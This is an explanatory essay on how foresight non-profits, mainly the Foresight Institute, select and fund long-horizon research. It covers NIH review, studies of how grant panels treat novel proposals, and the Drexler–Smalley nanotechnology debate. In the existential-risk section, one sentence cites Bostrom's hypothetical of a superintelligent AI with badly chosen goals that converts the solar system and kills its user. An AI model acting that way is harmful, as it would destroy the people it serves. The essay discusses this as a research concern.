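# How non-profit foresight organisations select and fund long-horizon technologies, including AI safety

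## What foresight organisations do and how research money is usually allocated

A foresight organisation is a non-profit that studies possible long-term futures. Many only publish forecasts or train people to think further ahead. A smaller group also raises money and spends it on technologies that its staff expect to matter decades from now, because they believe universities, governments and companies will not fund them early enough. The best known of these is the Foresight Institute in San Francisco. Christine Peterson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler founded it in 1986, according to the institute's records. It now makes grants in AI safety, neurotechnology, longevity research and nanotechnology. The institute says it works in areas "too ambitious or interdisciplinary for legacy institutions". Legacy institutions are the established funders, meaning the agencies, universities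 and large foundations that allocate research money through standing programmes.

### Studying the future and paying for it

Paul Baran, Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon founded the Institute for the Future (IFTF) in 1968 as a spin-off from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, with early support from the Ford Foundation. It began with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. According to IFTF's *Imagine IF*, businesses, governments and charities now come to it for forecasts, custom research and training. The Pardee Institute at the University of Denver does similar work. It maintains International Futures, a computer model of world development in which users change an assumption and compare the futures that result. The institute states explicitly that the model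 does not make predictions.

The Long Now Foundation, which Stewart Brand, Danny Hillis and Brian Eno set up in 1996, works mainly on how the public thinks about time. It runs a lecture series, two publications and a bar in San Francisco that doubles as an event space. It is also directing an engineering project to build a monumental mechanical clock meant to keep time for 10,000 years. Jeff Bezos is paying for the first full-scale version.

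Foresight organisations that fund technology, unlike those that only forecast it, have to choose recipients, amounts and deadlines for work that may not show results for a generation. The natural comparison is with how most public research money is allocated.

### The ordinary route of a research grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, is a useful example because it documents every step. A researcher applies to a standing programme. NIH staff check the application and, as Vanderbilt University School of Medicine explains to its applicants, assign it to one of the agency's institutes and to a study section, a panel of scientists with relevant expertise. Before the panel meets, at least three reviewers read the application and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9. These scores help the panel decide which applications to discuss. An application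 the panel does not discuss gets no overall score, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from NINDS, the NIH's neurology institute.

For the rest, the final score is the panel's average multiplied by ten, so 10 is the best possible result and 90 the worst. NIH turns many of these scores into percentiles, which rank an application against the others that the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings. An advisory council at the institute then considers whether the work fits the institute's programme and public health needs. The panel and council advise the institute's director, who makes the final decision.

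Until recently, about half of NIH's institutes used a payline, a cut-off on the ranked list of applications, to simplify the director's decision. Directors normally funded applications inside the line but made exceptions on both sides of it. NIH (2025) abandoned paylines from January 2026, and directors now weigh the full reviews together with institute priorities, career stage, geography and available funds. Jon Lorsch, the deputy director for outside research, gave one reason at an NIH (2026) webinar. Three reviewers who each give a 3 can produce a final score of 30, but so can three who start at 1, 3 and 6, and nobody can tell from the score that one reviewer of the second proposal thought it exceptional. One would expect an unfamiliar idea to divide reviewers in this way.

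This process can exclude a whole field at three points, the first of which is referral. An application has to be assigned to an institute before any scientist reads it, and a field that crosses several disciplines may not fit any institute. Foresight Institute's *AI-first science* call for proposals describes nanotechnology as "too transdisciplinary for academia and too early for venture funding". The institute is not neutral about nanotechnology, but people elsewhere describe a similar gap. *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argues for focused research organisations, which are non-profit teams with a fixed lifetime that work on problems academia does not reward and industry will not fund.

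A field may also have a programme but no reviewers who know the field. Panel members then apply the standards of the neighbouring fields they come from. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, said at the webinar that a very new approach can receive a weak score for methods, which can cause an application that otherwise looks strong to fail. Researchers had told Nora Volkow, who directs the National Institute on Drug Abuse, that panels were "very conservative" about risk. The percentile can make this worse because it compares an application from a new field with those the panel usually reviews.

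Research grants can also be too short for long-horizon technologies. A standard NIH project grant runs for up to five years, and a researcher who wants another needs results to show. Molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by positioning molecules with programmable machines, could not be developed that quickly. Its supporters could offer intermediate papers, but reviewers had no way to tell whether the papers were steps towards the goal.

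Foresight organisations can also favour short-term projects. Both Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) and its 2026 successor prioritise projects with concrete milestones within one to three years, because the institute expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to arrive soon. In this programme, the institute therefore wants results sooner than the agency whose gaps it hopes to fill.

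A gap in coverage does not prove that the missing field deserved funding. Panels should reject unworkable technologies, and outsiders may be unable to tell for many years whether a particular rejection was a mistake.

### The funding instruments

Foresight organisations use much the same funding instruments as other charities, but differ in who chooses the topic and when the money is paid out.

In an open grant programme, the funder names a broad area and applicants propose the projects. The Foresight Institute's Fast Grants programme, for example, gives small, quick awards to early-stage projects anywhere in biotechnology and nanotechnology. In a request for proposals (RFP), the funder specifies the work it wants and invites bids. The institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, which closed on 31 October 2026, was for projects on locally owned computing, on coordination and accountability,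 and on AI-driven biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Typical grants run from $30,000 to $100,000. Staff read the proposals first and send the strong ones to technical advisors for expert review, but there is no standing panel and no published ranking.

Some prizes reward past work and others reward reaching a set target, and the two have quite different effects. The Foresight Institute gave its Feynman Prize in nanotechnology, which rewards past work, to the biochemist David Baker in 2004, twenty years before he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This is good evidence that the institute can spot talent, but weak evidence of additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the money, because the winning work already existed. A prize for a set target is paid only on success. The institute's Feynman Grand Prize offers $250,000 to the first people to build both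 a nanoscale robotic arm with precise positional control and a nanoscale device that adds eight-bit numbers. The funder risks little, but competitors have to finance the attempt themselves.

A fellowship supports a person more than a project. The Foresight Institute's fellowship lasts one year and is for scientists, engineers and other innovators early in their careers. In regranting, an intermediary passes a donor's money on to projects it selects. For example, in the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2021 round, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger evaluated a $305,000 grant for a summer research fellowship on AI alignment. The fund's donors did not choose that fellowship themselves.

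With a restricted gift, by contrast, the donor names the purpose and the organisation may spend the money on nothing else. These gifts can be large enough to set an organisation's direction. In its audited accounts for 2024, the Foresight Institute (2026) reported about $8.0 million in contributions, of which donors had restricted about $6.9 million. About $4.5 million of the restricted contributions was cryptocurrency for AI safety and an endowment. At the end of the year the institute held $4.2 million in restricted funds, almost half of it in an endowment for whole brain emulation, which means running a model of a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The institute's choice of fields therefore depends partly on what its donors choose to fund.

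### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Donors usually pick causes because of a personal connection or a story in the news, according to *Strategic Cause Selection* by Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving recommends comparing causes deliberately. Foresight organisations commonly give three reasons for their choices: a problem's importance (its scale and severity), its neglectedness (whether it gets adequate attention and resources) and its tractability (how likely more resources are to produce meaningful progress). These definitions come from Coefficient Giving's *Abundance & Growth* page.

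Writers on effective altruism, the movement that popularised the scheme, often express it as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness can dominate the result. One million dollars raises spending in a $10 million field by 10%, and in a $10 billion field by 0.01%. If the other two terms were equal, the money would do a thousand times more good in the small field.

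A field may score high on neglectedness because specialists concluded that it would not work, in which case its tractability is near zero. The formula also rates whole fields, while funders pay for projects, and a crowded field can contain an excellent project that nobody has funded. Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate for a technology decades away, so in practice much of the argument for such technologies rests on importance and neglectedness.

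The Foresight Institute's 2025 RFP applies all three criteria without naming them. Applicants had to show that their work would affect existential risk from AI, was feasible within a short time and took an "underexplored" approach. The institute excluded general alignment research, saying that many other funders already focused on it. Established funders may also look for neglected questions. NIH (2026), for example, says that it prioritises "novel or under-explored questions". Foresight organisations and established funders disagree about who can recognise such questions.

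### Existential risk, AI safety and the order of inventions

The importance term often rests on existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) defined this as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought the subject was badly neglected, and remarked that scholars had written more about the dung fly. His examples included engineered viruses, self-replicating nanoscale machines and a superintelligent AI with badly chosen goals. Such an AI, if told to solve a mathematical problem, might convert the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked. AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm far less severe than an existential catastrophe. One part of it, alignment, tries to make a system pursue what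 people intend.

The same paper set out differential technological development, the idea that links these worries to funding technology. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, such as developing vaccines and sensors before biological weapons. In later work it is also called "differential technology development". Bostrom, who had presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, argues that bans are difficult because somebody will probably build any technology that is feasible and profitable. For something like a self-replicating weapon, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and sometimes their order.

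*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides protective technologies into defensive technologies, which limit the harm another technology can do; safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous; and substitutes, such as low-emission energy, which provide a similar benefit at lower risk. The approach works only if someone can both foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and the paper concludes that both are "sometimes viable". The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), makes the same claim under a different name. Both versions list philanthropic research funders among those who could use the idea. However, a grant-maker can carry out only half of this policy, because it can speed up a protective technology but has no power to slow a dangerous one.

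Sorting technologies into the two groups is also harder than the examples suggest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the case of AI that finds software vulnerabilities, which helps both defenders and attackers, so the outcome depends on whether defenders deploy it first. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom favoured developing superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could help with other risks. He saw little safety benefit in developing nanotechnology first unless it led to superintelligence through brain emulation. A reader who thinks AI is the greatest danger could accept Bostrom's principle but reverse his order.

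*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic that defensive technology alone can prevent catastrophe, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. The paper also says that faster defensive work might avert some risks. That is enough reason to fund such work, but not to rely on grants to prevent catastrophe.

### The seven cases

The cases in this reference all involve non-profits that took a long view in choosing a field, backed it with money or organised effort, and left enough of a public record for outsiders to examine the choice. Five cover subjects in which the Foresight Institute has been active: molecular nanotechnology, the mapping of technical fields, AI grants, cooperation among people and AI systems, and brain emulation. The institute appears this often because it has been active for forty years and has used most of the instruments described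 above.

The other two cases are foresight organisations only in a loose sense. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of advanced technology and funds research. Grants to charitable organisations made up $7.3 million of its $17.4 million in spending in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund studies the future even less. It organises a process through which wealthy donors, chiefly the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, divide money among applicants. It belongs here because its method is an unusual alternative to the ranked list.

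## Do established funders pass over ambitious research?

All seven cases start from the belief that established funders pass over ambitious work. Many scientists share this belief, although Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) noted in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that there was "surprisingly little evidence" for it. Most existing studies cover medical and other academic research, and they measure how reviewers treat individual proposals or applicants.

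A panel is biased if it marks a proposal down for being unfamiliar or risky when the proposal is worth as much on average as its rivals. But panel members may also mark a proposal down because they think the idea will not work. Funders ask them to judge this, though they can be wrong. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) recounts how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked two of them. They all opposed the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. NIH funded the grant but advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He spent nearly all his effort on that project anyway, had strong evidence that the method worked within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

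The reviewers' objection was a technical forecast that turned out to be wrong, and NIH funded the work anyway. People still cite this story as evidence that funders are timid.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at Harvard Medical School. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. The researchers recruited 142 senior and junior faculty as reviewers and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what anyone else thought of it.

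To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of life-science papers. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the expected score by 2.67 points, slightly more than one standard deviation. This estimate uses only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, because the researchers needed details of the applicants' records to adjust for quality. Nearly all the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel, a little more novelty raised the score.

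The researchers assigned reviewers at random but had no way to randomise how novel a proposal was. Even after adjusting for the applicant's publications and citations, the topic and several features of the text, they could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. The setting also differed from a study section. The proposals were about six pages long, the reviewers never met, and the immediate reward was a $2,500 prize and a better chance at a later seed grant.

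In the same experiment, reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had, and the specialists closest to a proposal were the harshest. This is awkward for foresight organisations, because a panel without specialists may be more generous to a new field than a panel of insiders would be. However, all the reviewers were medical researchers, so the result may not apply to a biologist judging a nanotechnology proposal.

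### Grant records in Europe and the United States

The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007, is a harder test because its founding mission was to support "high risk/high gain" research. It told panel members not to avoid risk, and its grants averaged about €2 million over five years. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) analysed about 8,700 applications from 2007 to 2013. They classed an applicant as novel if at least one of the applicant's papers from the previous five years was in the most novel 1% of its field. They judged a paper's novelty by whether it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. About 14% of applicants qualified as novel.

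Raw success rates showed no strong bias against applicants with highly novel papers, but a penalty appeared when the researchers compared applicants with similar publication records in the same field and country. Their coefficients imply that an applicant with a 10% chance of a grant would have had about a 7% chance with a highly novel paper on record. A very highly cited paper would have raised the same applicant's chance to about 20%, and citations reduced the penalty for novelty but did not remove it.

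The published version, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan's *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), reports that the penalty was strongest for early-career applicants and for those outside top institutions. Early-career winners went on to produce more novel work than comparable rejected applicants, partly because the rejected applicants cut back on it. The researchers cautiously suggest that rejected applicants had learned that novelty is not rewarded.

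Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business, a research policy news service, that the difference was slight and that many novel applicants do win grants. She added that the researchers had not seen the proposals or the panels' comments. This is a serious limitation, because a scientist with one unusual paper may propose something ordinary. But Leptin conceded that proposals straddling fields have a slightly lower chance, and said the council had removed feasibility from the first step of evaluation because it worked against high-risk projects.

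Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at NIH instead, using 103,164 funding periods of its standard project grants between 1980 and 2015. They asked whether riskier grants were less likely to win renewal. Since nobody agrees on how to measure risk in science, they used four measures and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each:

| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
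|---|---|---|
| Results that were either hits or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupted earlier research | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A change of direction by the investigator | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Distance from what others in the field studied | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Novelty, by contrast, was associated with higher renewal rates. This seems to contradict the Harvard experiment, but Boudreau and colleagues measured reactions to an untested idea, while a renewal panel can see what the first grant produced. The ideas reviewers liked least may also have been rejected at the first application and so never entered the NIH data. Azoulay (2023) had earlier proposed that NIH use its confidential records of unsuccessful applications to check for a penalty for novelty at that stage.

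Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that some penalty for risk may be sensible, since a public agency has to show steady results, but they suspect that the actual penalty is too large. Among the grants that won renewal, later patents cited the riskier ones more often, as one would expect if panels had held riskier work to a higher standard.

### Longer grants and tolerance of failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American non-profit, funds biologists on different terms from NIH. It chooses people instead of projects, appoints them for about five years and usually renews them at least once. Those it drops get two more years of money while they look for other support. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso followed 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes who still depended largely on NIH. They gave more weight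 to prize winners whose records resembled those of the Hughes scientists.

Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and of papers in the most cited 1% by about 97%. The Hughes scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper, and their topics changed more. The failures are the best sign that the terms of the grant changed how people worked, because merely picking rising stars would not obviously produce more of them.

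The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers had no list of runners-up for Hughes appointments, so they could not rule out that the selectors recognised qualities missing from the data. Hughes scientists also had larger budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. A funder that offered similarly long terms without the larger budgets might get much weaker results.

The results show that patient, flexible funding leads able scientists to take more risks, but not that NIH panels reject good ideas. Howard Hughes is itself an established funder, which was spending almost $700 million a year when the researchers wrote. It has supported exploratory work on a large scale for decades, though only for scientists with outstanding records.

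### What review scores predict

NIH reviewers could recognise some of the work that later had the most influence, which is some evidence that panels don't systematically reject the best ideas. Across 137,215 standard NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, better review scores went with better results, even among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. They also produced 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%, a wider gap than for papers overall.

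These figures cover only funded grants, so they cannot show what happened to the ideas that NIH turned down. Funded grants also varied widely. The mean grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15% difference is small compared with the ordinary variation between two grants. This helps explain why a literature review quoted in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* could still call peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

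About 1% of the funded grants were exceptions, with scores worse than the 50th percentile, and they did better than their scores predicted. The officials who made these exceptions apparently knew something that the panel's scores didn't reflect. But they rarely made exceptions, and good results from such a small, hand-picked group don't show that they would choose as well if they made them often.

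### Ambitious or unworkable

None of these studies can fully separate reviewers' dislike of ambition from their belief that an idea will fail. Neither the ERC data nor the NIH renewal data include reviewers' reasons. Both can show that a certain kind of applicant or grant did worse than similar ones, but either explanation could account for that.

The Harvard experiment provides the closest evidence. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reported that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile places, and that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of this drop. If that is right, reviewers marked down novel proposals that they thought could be carried out. The researchers favour the explanation that experts misjudge ideas outside their knowledge. Such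 misjudgment would be different from a dislike of ambition or a sound technical objection, and the reviewers may not have been aware of it.

A funder could learn whether rejected proposals deserved money only by supporting some of them at random and following the results for many years. Azoulay has proposed randomised trials of changes to NIH's review process, which would at least show whether different procedures select different work.

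Even a perfect study of review scores would miss proposals that nobody wrote because no funder would have considered them. Researchers in molecular manufacturing, for example, had no federal programme to apply to.

### Averages and champions

Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. Researchers measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all reviewers give a proposal the same score and close to 0 when scores for the same proposal are barely more alike than scores for different proposals. *Individual versus general structured feedback* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, reports very high agreement in a large European fellowship and training scheme, perhaps partly because most of the applications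 were strong.

Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Funders choose among the strong applications, where reviewers disagree most. The causes of this disagreement are hard to identify. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they tested had only small effects on disagreement.

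The rule for combining scores therefore matters a lot. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, where 10 is the best. Proposal A gets 7, 7 and 7, and Proposal B gets 10, 9 and 1.

| Rule | A | B | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.0 | 6.67 | A |
| Middle score | 7 | 9 | B |
| Highest score (one champion decides) | 7 | 10 | B |

Two of the three reviewers prefer B, but the third reviewer's low score gives A the higher average. If that reviewer had given B a 3 instead of a 1, B would have won under every rule. A champion rule prevents one reviewer from vetoing a proposal this way, but it would also rank a proposal with scores of 10, 1 and 1 above A. The more judges a funder has, the more likely it is that one of them will be wildly enthusiastic about a bad idea. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a version of the champion rule, in which a single judge can get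 a project funded.

Scientists seem to want something in between. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers with a record of NIH funding to rank real project summaries with invented review scores. Participants would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. At that rate, Proposal B's variance of about 16 would be worth 1.6 points, enough to beat A easily. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from sets of thirty scores on a nine-point scale. In the paper's simulations, using the preferences of the participants who knew a subject best changed about 10% of funding decisions. When budgets shrank, participants cut the disputed projects first.

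Carson and colleagues measured scientists' preferences, and NIH has not released the individual scores that would show whether its disputed proposals led to more breakthroughs. In the Harvard experiment, the most novel proposals received lower scores but drew no more disagreement than the others, which casts doubt on the idea behind champion rules, that novel proposals split the panel. A champion rule helps proposals like B, on which reviewers disagree, but not an idea that all three reviewers rate at 4.

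### Public agencies that take more risk

Governments have tried for years to make research funding less cautious, with mixed results. The US National Science Foundation once ran a scheme of small exploratory grants that its own officers awarded without outside review. According to Veugelers and colleagues, a 2013 evaluation found that the officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available, even though several of the projects had transformative results. A Swiss programme for breakthrough research attracted scientists who favoured novel work, but funded them less often than other applicants.

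NIH has high-risk awards, but Stephan and Franzoni (2023) note that those run from the director's office account for a fraction of its spending. Its more numerous exploratory grants are short and small, and scientists use them to prepare for a standard grant, which gives them a reason to publish quickly. Now that NIH has dropped paylines, its directors have more room to back a proposal that divided reviewers, but they are not required to.

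Newer agencies have changed who chooses projects. Parliament created Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 with an initial budget of £800 million, modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. ARIA hires programme directors for a few years to define a technical goal and assemble projects to reach it. In December 2025 the National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a programme for full-time research teams outside the usual university structure, with payment tied to milestones. These teams closely resemble the focused research organisations that non-profits had promoted. The older American scheme suggests that giving officials discretion is not enough, and that much will depend on whether ARIA's directors keep their jobs and reputations when projects fail.

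These agencies also weaken the foresight organisations' claim to fill a gap. ARIA's initial budget was roughly a hundred times what the Foresight Institute received in contributions in 2024. When a public agency of that size enters a field, a small grant there probably makes less difference, unless it comes earlier than the agency's funding or goes to people the agency would not consider.

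## The Foresight Institute and molecular nanotechnology

The Foresight Institute's founders had chosen their technology before they set it up. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer who had studied at MIT, published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule. That year he, Christine Peterson and James Bennett set up the institute to promote the idea. Many of its first members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for human settlements in space, and they wanted a smaller group devoted to nanotechnology. The founders chose molecular manufacturing because they believed it was coming and would matter enormously, not by comparing it with other causes, as Coefficient Giving now advises donors to do.

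The institute had little money to give away at first, so it mostly tried to persuade people. *Padrões sociointelectuais da pesquisa em nanoescala* (Shinn and Marcovich, 2009) describes the institute's aim as educating the public, scientists and engineers, policymakers and companies. In October 1989 it held its first research conference, which Stanford's computer science department hosted. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, gave money in 1991 for two offshoots, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology. The institute began awarding a prize in 1993. From 2005 to 2009 it called itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute, then went back to its old name and later took up AI.

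### How molecular manufacturing would work

In ordinary chemistry, huge numbers of molecules move at random, and chemists control the product by choosing the ingredients and conditions. Drexler proposed to control where the molecules meet, a method he called mechanosynthesis. A tiny arm would hold a reactive fragment of a molecule at its tip and press it against a chosen spot on a workpiece until it bonded. The arm would then pick up another fragment and repeat the cycle, perhaps a million times a second.

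The fragment has to bond more strongly to the workpiece than to the tip, or the arm will carry it away again. The arm also has to be stiff, because heat makes everything at this scale shake. The typical size of the shaking is

displacement = √(kT ÷ stiffness)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would shake by about 0.02 nanometres. Most chemical bonds are between 0.1 and 0.2 nanometres long, so such an arm could reliably reach the right atom. It is much harder to know whether the intended reaction would follow.

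A single molecular-scale arm would make almost nothing in a human lifetime. Drexler's early answer was the assembler, a programmable machine that could build many things, including copies of itself, so that the number of machines would keep doubling. A precedent was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins by linking amino acids in the exact order set by genetic instructions. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed starting with engineered proteins. His later work focused on hard, dry machines made of diamond-like materials.

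Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) contains designs for molecular motors, pumps and valves, all worked out by calculation. According to Shinn and Marcovich, the Caltech chemist William Goddard simulated some of these designs in 1993 and found them mechanically conceivable once certain errors were corrected. In *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006), Steven Edwards complained that Drexler described a manipulator arm of four million atoms without saying which atoms they were or how anyone would put them together.

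### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the ball-shaped carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene. Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers were impossible. Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal that year, and Drexler followed it with two open letters in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented their last exchange in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* and introduced both men as among nanotechnology's biggest advocates.

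Smalley's most famous objection was that a machine would need too many "fingers" to control a chemical reaction. He argued that all the atoms near the new bond affect one another, so the machine would have to control many of them at once, each with its own manipulator. Because the manipulators would also be made of atoms, they would not all fit in a space about a nanometre across. Drexler's group answered that many reactions involve only two molecules, so a surface can hold one and a single tip can hold the other. Experimenters had already carried out some reactions this way with scanning tunnelling microscopes, whose tips can move individual atoms.

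Smalley also said that the manipulator's fingers would be sticky and would often fail to release an atom in the right place. Drexler's group accepted that this would rule out some reactions, but saw no reason to think it would rule out all of them.

Their best counterexample was the ribosome, which could not work if the two problems were fundamental, as Smalley had claimed. By 2003 Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, and he and Drexler then argued about what such a machine could make. Smalley said that enzymes need water and that biology, for all its variety, cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his mature machines would use neither enzymes nor solvents.

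Smalley's claim about water was too strong. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who defended Drexler, pointed to experiments in which enzymes had worked in other liquids. Six months after the exchange, Drexler wrote in a letter that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse this argument. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reproduces the letter.

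Smalley and Drexler disagreed mainly about whether pushing two molecules together in the right place produces the right reaction. Smalley thought it usually would not, because simple mechanical motion cannot steer all the atoms involved. Drexler relied on transition-state theory, which estimates reaction rates from the energy barrier that the reactants must cross. If a machine keeps stray molecules away, most side reactions cannot start. Drexler calculated that, with well-chosen reactants, the intended reaction could run a million times a second as reliably as a computer switch. Only experiments could show whether he was right, and neither man had any that came close to those conditions.

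They also argued about speed. Smalley supposed that an assembler could place a billion atoms a second. At that rate, one machine would need about 19 million years to place a mole of atoms (6 × 10²³, or 12 grams of carbon). But if the machine contained a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second. After sixty doublings there would be about 10¹⁸ machines, which together could place a mole in about half a millisecond. Drexler's group objected that *Nanosystems* assumed only a million placements a second, and that machines running at Smalley's rate would overheat and fall apart. At the slower rate, sixty doublings would take about 17 hours. This makes runaway replication less dramatic, but it doesn't affect whether the chemistry works.

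Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had read essays by school pupils, nearly half of whom believed self-replicating nanorobots were possible. Drexler thought the long-term dangers made the research more important, and that denying that the technology was possible would only confuse public discussion of those dangers.

Drexler had the stronger argument on whether assemblers were impossible. Smalley tried to show that no assembler could work, but the ribosome is a counterexample to the general version of his argument. The New Atlantis (2004) went further, stating that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since *Nanosystems*. But critics could hardly refute a machine whose parts nobody had fully specified. A funder also needs more than the failure of an impossibility proof, and Drexler had calculations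 but no working sequence of reactions.

### Where the federal money went

By the time of the debate, the United States was spending heavily on nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech in 2000, and Shinn and Marcovich put its budget at almost $1.5 billion by 2009. Most of the money went to materials science and nanoscale devices, and very little to molecular manufacturing.

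Drexler's supporters blamed politics. According to the Foresight Nanotech Institute, Smalley attacked assemblers to protect the initiative's funding, after the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* in April 2000 that the technology could be abused. The blog post *clash of nanotech titans* (2003) argued that government and business had adopted Smalley's view because it was convenient, without studying the science carefully. Smalley did have interests to protect, since he had founded a company that made carbon nanotubes. But the money may have gone to other work simply because thousands of chemists and physicists had projects on nanotubes, coatings or electronics that they could start at once, while hardly anyone could have written a credible proposal to build an assembler.

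The institute may have helped to raise this money. The New Atlantis claimed that when lawmakers discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had Drexler's vision in mind and thought they were investing in it. Shinn and Marcovich judge that Drexler's writing, lobbying and testimony were highly important to the growth of American funding, though not decisive. If so, the institute's largest effect on research budgets was to help fund nanotechnology other than the molecular manufacturing it promoted. This funding also made it harder to judge how neglected molecular manufacturing was, because total spending on "nanotechnology" after 2000 suggested a crowded field, while molecular manufacturing remained nearly as short of money as before.

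In 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published the result in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*, its review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The committee found that nobody could reliably predict such systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency, or say which line of research was most likely to lead to them, though it did not call molecular manufacturing impossible. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

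This verdict was fairer than Smalley's, and it gave Drexler's supporters a goal. They lacked the experimental evidence needed to reach it, because they needed grants to do many experiments and could not win grants without having already done some.

By then Drexler's standing among scientists had fallen. Ed Regis, who had earlier written a sympathetic book about nanotechnology, described in *Wired* in 2004 how the field's best-known founder had ended up on its margins. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block thought that Drexler and the futurists around the institute had taken too much from science fiction, and that nanoscience had to escape the "giggle factor" to be taken seriously. Block's complaint did not address Drexler's calculations, but reputation matters a great deal to an organisation whose main work is persuading other people to fund a field. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig instead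 criticised established scientists for dismissing the dangerous version of nanotechnology to protect their own funding.

### Safety guidelines for machines that did not exist

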